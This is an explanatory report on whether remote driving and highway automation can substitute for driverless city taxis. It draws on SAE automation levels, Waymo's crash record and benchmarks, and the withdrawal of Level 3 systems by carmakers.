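# Remote Driving and Highway Automation as Substitutes for Full Self-Driving in Cities

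## The three routes and the trip used to compare them

A driverless car carries people or goods without anyone on board who has to drive. Companies already run driverless taxis on city streets, where the car has to cope with crossings, cyclists, roadworks and pedestrians who step out between parked vans. Getting a computer to do that is hard, and engineers have proposed two ways around it. A person can drive the car from an office over a mobile network, or the car can drive itself on highways only, while a human drives on the streets at either end. Several of the terms used to describe these systems sound alike but mean different things, so they need defining before we can judge whether either substitute, or the two together, can do the work of a driverless city taxi.

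### Driving tasks, domains and levels

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers. Its central term is the dynamic driving task, which means the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road. The task includes planning and signaling a lane change, but not choosing the destination or departure time.

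The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, hours) that engineers designed a driving system to handle. One of SAE's examples is a system that works only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings. Such a system might drive well in a freeway traffic jam but be unable to handle the first junction after the exit.

SAE grades automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive wherever a person could. Three of the grades in between matter for city trips:

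- **Level 2 (partial automation):** the car steers and controls its speed while a person in it watches the road at all times. On a freeway, for example, the car holds its lane and its distance from the car ahead, and the driver brakes for debris that the system has missed.
- **Level 3 (conditional automation):** the car does the whole driving task in set conditions, and a person in it must take over when asked. For example, the system drives through a freeway jam, comes upon a crash scene and alerts the person, who then steers around it.
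- **Level 4 (driverless operation):** the car does the whole driving task within its domain and brings itself to a safe stop with no human help. For example, a car in a mapped city center develops a fault, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons assistance.

A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can run at Level 2 on one road and Level 4 on another.

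Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when something goes wrong. A Level 3 system alerts the person in the driver's seat, keeps driving for at least several seconds, and then relies on that person to respond. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves if a shoulder is free, but SAE does not count that as Level 4, which requires the car to manage a stop whenever it needs one. The person therefore has to stay in the driver's seat, ready to respond, at Level 3 but is a passenger at Level 4.

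A minimal risk maneuver is what the car does by itself to reach a stable stop when the trip cannot safely go on, such as moving out of the traffic lanes after a computer failure on the freeway. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) excludes merely braking without analyzing what is around the car, such as a vehicle close behind, even if the car comes to rest unharmed.

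### Who steers and who decides

In remote driving, a person outside the car steers, brakes and accelerates it in real time over a network. In remote assistance, an automated system keeps driving, and a person outside the car gives it advice or information on request. SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because people use it for both.

Remote driving and remote assistance differ in who steers and who decides whether the car makes a move. In remote driving, the person at the desk does both, while in remote assistance the automated system on board does. SAE gives the example of a driverless car that meets unannounced roadworks and cannot find a way past. A remote assistant supplies a new path, and the car then drives along it by itself. In another example, the car stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

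Most American driverless companies say their remote staff assist the car rather than drive it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who answer specific requests from the car's system, which can use the answer or reject it. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) states on behalf of Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, that its design gives remote staff no means of steering, braking or accelerating. Tesla is the exception, because its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Tesla's letter to Markey describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of an awkward position. In China, Baidu launched its robotaxis with remote operators who could take control if necessary, according to The Irish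 Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025). A single service can therefore use both remote assistance and remote driving, so it is more useful to ask which one it depends on for an ordinary trip.

Public debate has largely lost the distinction between advising a car and driving it remotely. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines. He told the senators that they give guidance and do not drive, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Even so, the headline of Sims (2026), *Waymo Admits That Its Autopilot Is Often Just Guys from the Philippines*, implied that the advisers were driving, and The Daily Dot collected posts from people who concluded that someone overseas was controlling the cars.

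The companies are partly to blame. All seven refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff step in, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff give occasional advice or constant help. Marketing also contributed. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, blames the backlash on years of hype about getting rid of human drivers completely.

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, also raises a more serious objection in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that a remote worker who tells a car what color a traffic light is has done part of the driving task, whatever the company calls the job. On this view, a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it requests help.

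The SAE text gives Koopman some support, since it lists recognizing objects and events as part of the driving task. But SAE still classifies the case of the empty bag as assistance, even though the assistant recognizes an object. SAE distinguishes advice from control, so a person can do a little of the recognition without being considered in control. This distinction is workable for classifying services but is a weaker guide to their safety, because a system can reject bad advice only if it can detect that the advice is bad. Markey's office cites a finding by federal crash investigators that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

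The British standards body BSI (2023) counts monitoring the road from afar as remote driving if the watcher stands ready for an immediate, safety-critical intervention. Someone who follows one car on a screen with a hand near the brake is therefore a remote driver under the British definition, even on a day when they never touch it. Waymo's agents do not watch cars continuously, so they fall outside the definition. The difference also affects cost, because a full-time watcher works as many hours as a full-time driver.

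### Three ways to run the car

A remotely driven car needs cameras, antennas and a good mobile connection, and its driver works at a desk. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, describe the equipment that Vay, Hans's employer, used in Las Vegas. An electric Kia with added cameras and modems sends video to three screens and street noise to headphones, and the driver controls the car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals. The domain in their study covered streets with speed limits up to 35 mph (56 km/h), in daylight and without rain, snow or ice. SAE defined the concept of a domain for automated systems, but Brettin and colleagues also apply it to remote driving, reasoning that a remotely driven car must still be able to stop itself safely when the connection fails.

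Highway automation lets a computer drive only on access-controlled roads. With a Level 3 system, the person in the driver's seat must remain available while the computer drives. With a Level 4 system, that person is a passenger until the exit and starts driving again on the ramp. SAE calls both "sub-trip" features because a human has to drive for at least part of every trip.

The third route, which the other two would replace, is Level 4 driving on city streets. The car drives itself from pick-up to drop-off inside a mapped area, and remote assistants advise it when it sends a request. SAE calls this a "full-trip" feature.

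Remote driving and highway automation looked like shortcuts because city streets demand judgment about other people, and both offered a way to avoid automating that judgment. A remote driver supplies it without years of software development. Hans and Adamy call remote driving a bridge toward automation in cities, useful where an automated system reaches the limits of its domain. Highway automation stays on roads that have no crossings and, normally, no pedestrians.

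Neither shortcut fully solves the hard part. Highway automation still requires someone else to drive on city streets. Remote driving still requires a way to keep the car safe if the operator loses the connection, a problem Brettin and colleagues illustrate with a construction site. An automated car stops at the site because the roadworks lie outside its domain, and a remote operator takes over to drive it through. Halfway along, the connection degrades. The operator can no longer control the car properly, and the automated system wasn't designed to drive there, so there may be nothing on board that can carry out a proper minimal risk maneuver. The car could hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

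### Four tests for a substitute

An alternative can substitute for driverless city service if it passes four tests, which require more than moving a car for a while without a driver in it.

1. **The service covers the trip door to door.** SAE defines a trip as the whole way from origin to destination. Highway automation on its own fails here by definition, whatever its quality on the highway.
2. **Nobody in the car has to drive.** This includes being on call to drive, which rules out Level 3 with the passenger as backup. Children, people without a license and people who have been drinking can all use a driverless taxi.
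3. **It is at least as safe as human driving.** Regulators have begun to set the bar at this height. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports the adoption of the first global regulation for fully automated driving systems, and Autonomous Vehicle International notes that it requires them to match or exceed a competent human driver. A remotely driven car does not pass automatically just because its driver is human. That person sees the road late, through cameras, and cannot feel the car move, so the fair comparison is with the same person behind the wheel.
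4. **Its staffing can grow with the fleet.** The number of remote workers must rise much more slowly than the number of cars. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 cars, though not all of those cars would have been on the road at once. A remote driver at the wheel handles one car.

The staffing test is partly about money. A company could pass the other three tests with one remote driver per car and run a good taxi service, but it would still have to pay a driver for every car.

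### The example trip

The numerical comparison of the routes uses a 16 km trip that starts and ends on city streets, with a highway in between. All distances and speeds are round figures assumed for a plausible trip across a large city, not taken from a travel survey.

| Stretch | Distance | Average speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 3 km | 24 km/h | 7.5 min |
| Highway | 10 km | 100 km/h | 6 min |
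| City streets | 3 km | 24 km/h | 7.5 min |
| Whole trip | 16 km | about 46 km/h | 21 min |

The highway makes up 63% of the trip's distance but 29% of its time. A company could advertise that its cars drive most of the kilometers themselves, even though the 15 minutes on the streets would still need a driver. Minutes are the better measure for staffing because companies pay drivers by the hour.

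The split between street and highway time depends on the assumed street speed, but not enough to reverse it. The street driving takes 20 minutes at 18 km/h in heavy traffic and 12 minutes at 30 km/h, which is still twice as long as the highway driving. Distance matters more, because 50 km of highway in the middle would take up most of the trip, and highway automation couldn't be used at all on a trip that never left the streets.

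Remote driving has the opposite gap, at least under the conditions Hans and Adamy studied. With their 35 mph limit, it could be used on the ordinary streets at both ends of the trip but not on the 10 km in the middle.

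## The standard to meet: driverless cars in cities today

Remote driving and highway automation have to match the driverless car services that already exist in cities. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest one in the United States. Its cars have driven far enough without anyone at the wheel for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers.

### A left turn, step by step

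In an unprotected left turn, the light is green but there is no arrow, so oncoming traffic has priority and the driver has to find a gap. The driver must also check the crosswalk on the street the car is about to enter. A driverless system splits this job into stages and repeats all of them many times a second.

To sense the car's surroundings, most companies combine cameras, which pick up the color of traffic lights, with lidar, which measures shapes and distances using laser pulses, and radar, which measures how fast things are approaching. The software matches these measurements to a stored map of lanes, stop lines and signals to locate the car to within centimeters.

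In the next step, recognition, the software groups the measurements into objects, labels each one (car, cyclist, pedestrian) and tracks it from moment to moment to get its speed and heading. If a van waiting to turn the other way hides the lane behind it, the software has to treat that lane as unknown rather than empty, because a motorcycle could be coming along it.

The system then predicts what each road user might do, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. For example, an oncoming car will probably go straight, but it might slow down to turn. A pedestrian at the curb might wait or step out.

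The planning system uses these predictions to decide whether to go or wait. Suppose the car starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s² and has to travel 15 m before its rear end clears the oncoming lanes. That takes √(2 × 15 ÷ 2), or about 3.9 seconds. With a safety margin of 2 seconds, the car needs a gap of 5.9 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 82 m in that time, but one at 70 km/h covers about 114 m. A 90 m gap would be enough for the first car but not the second, so the system can't assume that everyone keeps to the speed limit. The crosswalk also has to be clear before the car sets off, or the car may have to stop for a pedestrian while its side is facing the oncoming traffic.

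Throughout the turn, the system checks whether it is still within its operational design domain. Heavy rain can weaken the lidar signal, a camera can fail, or a police officer may be directing traffic against the lights. Depending on the problem, the car can wait, take another route, ask a remote assistant for advice or begin a minimal risk maneuver. If the car is halfway through the turn, it is usually safest to finish and pull over on the far side, which is why driverless cars carry backup brakes, steering and power.

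A stop that protects the passengers can still endanger other people. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes a stalled, empty Waymo car in Dallas that got in the way of fire trucks heading to a fatal gas explosion. Crash statistics don't include that kind of harm.

Federal crash reports suggest that driverless cars handle left turns well. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types in reports from all American driverless operators with a national sample of crashes reported to police. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Jang used a language model to sort the written crash reports by type and could not directly check its accuracy on this type, but the model would have to miss more than half of these crashes to account for the whole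 difference. Route planning could also explain part of the difference, if the cars avoid difficult left turns.

### How far the services have come

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, according to a company figure in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). State records support a number of that size. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week.

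Sources differ on how many cities Waymo operates in. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) lists 14 cities at the start of September, before Waymo opened in Las Vegas. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas in November.

The fleet had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, up from 3,000 in February. Waymo reportedly plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. At half a million rides a week, 4,000 cars average about 18 rides a day each. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces a breakdown by Bloomberg from the start of September:

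| Metro area | Waymo cars | Service area |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 km² |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 km² |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 km² |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 km² |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 km² |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 km² |
| Nashville | over 100 | 155 km² |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 km² |
| Orlando | over 50 | 150 km² |
| Houston | over 50 | 130 km² |

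San Antonio, Denver and other new cities had a few dozen cars each. Some of the service areas have grown since then. Walford reports that Waymo announced an expansion of nearly 250 square miles (about 650 km²) across five metro areas in the fall.

Most driverless service is in three places. San Francisco has roughly one car per 0.7 km² and Houston has one per 2.6 km², so passengers in Houston probably wait longer. Anyone judging a substitute for Houston should compare it with the sparser service there, not San Francisco's.

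Door-to-door coverage is also limited. Both ends of a trip must lie inside the service area, and Waymo's cars currently avoid freeways after a Californian ban. On surface streets alone, the 16 km example trip would take about 40 minutes at 24 km/h instead of 21. The passenger still doesn't have to drive, but many people would choose a faster car with a driver.

Other companies are harder to measure. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas, and Baidu runs a large service in China. London still had no driverless service open to the public in mid-September 2026 because none of the three required approvals had been granted, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*. Baidu and its partner Freenow aim to start driverless tests there in 2027. Walford says their car costs about $37,000 to build, which weakens the old argument that driverless hardware is too expensive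 for a taxi.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crash data and updates it as new federal reports come out. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with no human driver. The company compared this record with what average human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same places, and found 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

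Injury crashes per million miles vary a lot from city to city, mainly because the human rate does:

| Area | Waymo's miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
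| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the crashes that human drivers would have had. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be about 73%, which is still large and probably a better estimate for a city with calmer streets.

The gains also differ by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. A driverless car can avoid hitting the car in front but has little control over the driver behind. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, found the same pattern. In its data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human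 drivers did, while other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often, Smart Cities Dive reports.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The comparison depends on the human crash rate as much as on Waymo's. Waymo estimates the human rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, so the 82% figure applies only to surface streets.

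The company then counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo knows only its own car's mileage in a collision, so the rate of crashed vehicles is the fair comparison. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022.

Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for them. It does not make this correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy centers have more crashes than quiet suburbs.

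Waymo's crash data come from reports that it must file under a federal order. The order covers very minor contact, and in 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report bumps like these, so Waymo focuses on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. Injury crashes include those that hurt anyone inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of fault. To identify serious-injury crashes, Waymo relies on the police officer's rating of the injuries. It excludes cases in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because the human data also exclude them.

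Since June 2025, operators have had to report damage without injury only if it exceeds $1,000, or if their car hit something or crashed alone. Waymo (2025) then dropped its comparison of minor damage, because no data on human drivers follow the same rule. This rule change doesn't affect the injury figures.

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals using the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare, independent events. Its injury rate corresponds to about 182 crashes. If we treat the human rate as exact, so that the only uncertainty is chance variation in Waymo's count, the reduction is between about 79% and 85%. Serious-injury crashes are much rarer, with 3 recorded and 58 expected at the human rate, so the range is wider, at about 85% to 99%.

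These intervals account only for random variation. An error in the human benchmark would shift the whole range, and the most obvious possible source of error is the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate used for this correction may not fit its cities. Without the correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The reduction is still large, but the 82% figure is less precise than it looks.

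### Objections to the record

**Waymo wrote the analysis.** Its staff also wrote the main papers behind the method, although these were peer reviewed, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the best independent check. The researchers took the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

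The two analyses give different results for San Francisco. IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes there, while Waymo's page shows a 90% reduction in injury crashes, the largest of any city listed. The difference may be partly because they count different kinds of crashes. According to Waymo, California police record too few crashes without injuries, so human drivers look safer in a count that includes those crashes. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

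Even IIHS depends on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of the crashes. Jang shows why the descriptions matter. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model identified only 7 of these from the operators' written accounts.

**The roads and cars are not typical.** Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and its main cities get little snow. The local benchmark accounts for much of this by comparing human drivers with Waymo's cars in the same places, but Waymo has no data to adjust for the time of day.

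The human-driven cars are also older on average, but their age explains very little of Waymo's advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than people driving newer cars with modern safety features.

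The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people, because there are no good figures for the miles they drive. This matters for remote driving because a company can train its drivers, test them for alcohol and limit their hours. Such a driver might beat the benchmark comfortably and still be less safe than Waymo.

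**Many of the cars are empty.** Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, and an empty car has no occupants who could be hurt in a crash. Among the more severe crashes of all operators, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure was 44% when the car had people in it, so Jang estimated that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in severity.

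That doesn't mean they explain 42% of Waymo's overall reduction, because Jang measured how bad the crashes were, not how often they happened. As a rough check, we can raise Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion, from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, which makes the reduction 72%. I think Waymo's strongest reply is that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in its car, and airbag crashes fell by 82% too.

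**Fatal crashes are too rare to compare.** American roads see about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, 271 million miles would produce three or four deaths, too few to tell a real difference from chance. Waymo therefore groups deaths with serious injuries, where the evidence is much stronger, instead of reporting them separately. It has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results help support the case for the software's safety, but they can't show whether it would cause new kinds of fatal crashes.

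**Other operators publish less.** American companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS notes that only Waymo volunteers it, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. Jang's method doesn't need mileage because it compares types of crash, but Waymo accounts for at least 79% of the driverless crashes in that comparison. The record therefore shows what one company has achieved, and a city considering another operator should request its mileage first.

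**The software keeps changing.** Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that miles driven with older software may be weak evidence about today's cars. But the results have been steady. Jang cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, and Waymo reported 82% after about 170 million miles and again after 271 million. More than a third of those 271 million miles were driven in the first half of 2026, so early software has little influence on the result.

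A fleet with a good average record can still have a specific defect. Its cars run the same software, so an error that one human driver might make can recur across the whole fleet. For example, Sataua reports that three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on a California freeway on November 5, 2026. Once the company has a software fix, it can also apply it to the whole fleet.

### How to read a short record

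Companies with new services often point out that nobody has been hurt, but these services have driven much less than Waymo. If no injury has occurred in *n* kilometers, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is about 3/*n* per kilometer, so a short distance without injuries doesn't rule out a high rate.

The rule follows from the Poisson distribution. If crashes happen at a rate *r* per kilometer, the chance of having none in *n* kilometers is e^(−*rn*). The upper bound is the rate at which that chance is 5%. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3.

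Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or 2.34 per million kilometers. If a remote driving service has covered 200,000 km of city streets without an injury crash, the 95% upper bound on its injury crash rate is 3 ÷ 200,000, or 15 per million kilometers. The service could therefore be more than six times as dangerous as the average human driver.

The service would need to drive about 1.28 million km (3 ÷ 2.34) without an injury crash to bring the upper bound down to the human rate. That is about 213,000 trips, since the example trip includes 6 km of city streets. In Phoenix, where human drivers crash less often, the distance is about 2.5 million km.

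Showing that a new service is as safe as Waymo takes longer. Waymo has about 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometers, so the new service would have to drive about 7.2 million km without an injury crash to bring the upper bound on its crash rate down to that level. Even a service exactly as safe as Waymo would expect about three injury crashes over that distance, so it would probably fail this test. A single crash in *n* kilometers raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. In practice, a company needs a record long enough to include some crashes, and then has to compare rates as Waymo does.

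The rule also assumes that the company reports every crash and that the risk stays constant. Kilometers with a safety driver on board don't count toward *n*, because that person may have prevented crashes that the car would have had on its own.

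## What highway automation with a driver on board covers

More than half of the new models on sale in the United States in 2023 were available with partial automation, according to IIHS (2024). Someone still has to sit in the driver's seat, and what that person is free to do depends on whether the system is Level 2 or Level 3.

### How a Level 2 system checks on the driver

A Level 2 highway system combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down behind slower traffic, with lane centering, which steers between the markings. Ford's BlueCruise is a well-documented example because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, examined it after two fatal crashes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes the version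 in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. To switch it on, the driver must look ahead and hold the wheel while the car is centered between visible lane markings. On Ford-approved highways, the driver can then let go of the wheel at speeds up to 80 mph (129 km/h).

A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road, the system responds in steps:

1. After 5 seconds, it shows a message and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the message comes first and the chime follows 3 seconds later.
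2. If the driver still doesn't look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert that the driver can feel.
3. If there is still no response, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

At 100 km/h, the car travels 139 m in the 5 seconds before the first alert, and it may not brake for everything in its way. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can misclassify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, can still react at those speeds, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the system to recognize a stationary vehicle reliably at night and at highway speed. The driver therefore has to watch for stopped vehicles and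 be ready to brake.

### The takeover request at Level 3

A Level 3 driver can look away from the road until the system issues a takeover request, so the driver monitoring checks that the person is in the seat and awake, not that they are watching.

When a Level 3 car approaches the exit on the example trip, the system can issue the takeover request early because the exit is on its map. It would have less warning of heavy rain or missing lane markings. In either case, the car alerts the driver and keeps steering and braking until the driver takes the wheel.

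If the driver doesn't respond, the alerts become more urgent. Under R157, the United Nations regulation for such Level 3 systems, the car normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it begins stopping by itself. It then turns on its hazard lights and slows to a halt in its lane, or on the shoulder if it can change lanes.

At 100 km/h, the car covers 278 m during those 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 7 seconds and 96 m to stop. The whole sequence takes 17 seconds and about 374 m, so the request has to come at least that far before the ramp. At 60 km/h, the sequence takes about 14 seconds and 200 m, which is one reason carmakers started with slow traffic.

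The car must also be able to finish the sequence after something breaks. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes' latest Level 2 system already has the sensors and computer for Level 3, but that the car would still need duplicate steering, braking and power systems. A Level 2 car doesn't need them because the driver is already watching.

### Coverage of the example trip

In free-flowing traffic, the systems cover the following shares of the 16 km, 21-minute example trip:

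| System | Share of distance | Share of time | Minutes the driver can look away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, highway speed | 62.5% | 29% | 0 |
| Level 3, highway speed | 62.5% | 29% | just under 6 |
| Level 3, up to 60 km/h | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If traffic slows to 40 km/h along the whole highway, the 10 km take 15 minutes and the trip takes 30. A traffic-jam system can then drive for half of the trip time, when the driver would most like a break. But drivers can't count on this, because the system switches off when the traffic clears.

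Whichever system the car has, a licensed person has to be on board to drive the streets before and after the highway. So the car can't carry a non-driver alone or travel empty to its next passenger, as a driverless taxi can. Highway automation can make a car owner's trip more comfortable, but a taxi company would still need a driver in every car.

### Why Mercedes and BMW gave up their first Level 3 systems

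Mercedes was the first company to sell a Level 3 system in the United States. In January 2026 it paused the system, Drive Pilot, and left it out of the updated S-Class, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. The next month, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* cited a German press report that BMW would drop Personal Pilot L3 from the 7 Series in late April. BMW's replacement is a Level 2 system that costs about a quarter as much and works at more than twice the speed.

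| System | Level | Top speed | Where it works | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, US | 3 | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Some highways in California and Nevada, by day and in good weather | $2,500 a year, plus the hardware |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany | 3 | 95 km/h | Approved motorways | about €6,000 to €7,000 |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 3 | 60 km/h | Approved German motorways, in good weather | €6,000 |
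| BMW Motorway Assistant | 2 | 130 km/h | Motorways, with the driver watching | €1,450, including a city assistant |

None of the three Level 3 systems could have driven the highway stretch of the example trip at 100 km/h. But at 95 km/h, the German version of Drive Pilot would have added only about 19 seconds to the trip, if the road and weather had been suitable.

Mercedes spokesman Tobias Mueller explained that the company did not want to offer customers a system that "doesn't have much benefits" when a better one was two or three years away. The company also told WardsAuto that certifying a Level 3 system state by state was complex. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, adds that Mercedes had a supply problem because it had ended its contract with Luminar, which made the system's lidar.

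BMW gave similar reasons. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved its program in 2025, citing high cost, complex testing and limited buyer interest.

S&P Global also points to liability, which rests with the manufacturer while a Level 3 system is driving but stays with the driver at Level 2. A carmaker that moves from Level 2 to Level 3 therefore pays for extra hardware and takes on the legal risk so that the customer can read emails in a traffic jam. S&P Global's view is that the early systems that were withdrawn worked but could not cover their costs.

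### Faster systems planned for 2027 and 2028

The obvious remedy is a Level 3 system that works at normal highway speed. Mercedes is developing one for up to 81 mph (130 km/h). R157 now allows that speed, with automatic lane changes, but only in countries that have adopted the change. S&P Global lists Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few that had done so by April 2026.

General Motors plans to launch its "eyes-off" system in 2028 on the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) reports that the company also wants to offer it on its big pickups and SUVs, its best-selling and most profitable vehicles. Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) reports that crossovers would follow, but that GM has given no date for the wider rollout.

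Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, told St. John and Householder (2026), in *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'*, that a group of other carmakers is also aiming for 2028, with systems that work at highway speeds and on more roads than today's. He expects customers to pay more for them because a driver who can look away gets some time back. GM is also testing the people who will have to take over, by putting volunteers in a simulator and measuring their eye movements, stress and sweating as they meet rain, roadworks and traffic.

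Volkswagen has a permit to test a Level 3 system in Hefei, China, and is aiming for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). S&P Global noted in April that China prohibited hands-free driving at both Level 2 and Level 3. If that rule stays, Level 3 will be less attractive there.

Level 2 is likely to spread faster than Level 3, which S&P Global expects to remain a small, slow-growing niche through 2030. Mercedes will launch a hands-free Level 2 system on approved American highways in spring 2027, with a top speed of 85 mph (137 km/h), according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. The system can change lanes, overtake and take off-ramps.

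### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Partial automation could make highways safer in theory. Adaptive cruise control keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, and lane centering should stop a car from drifting off the road. But cars with these systems usually also have automatic emergency braking, which is already known to prevent crashes, so it is difficult for researchers to separate its effect from that of partial automation.

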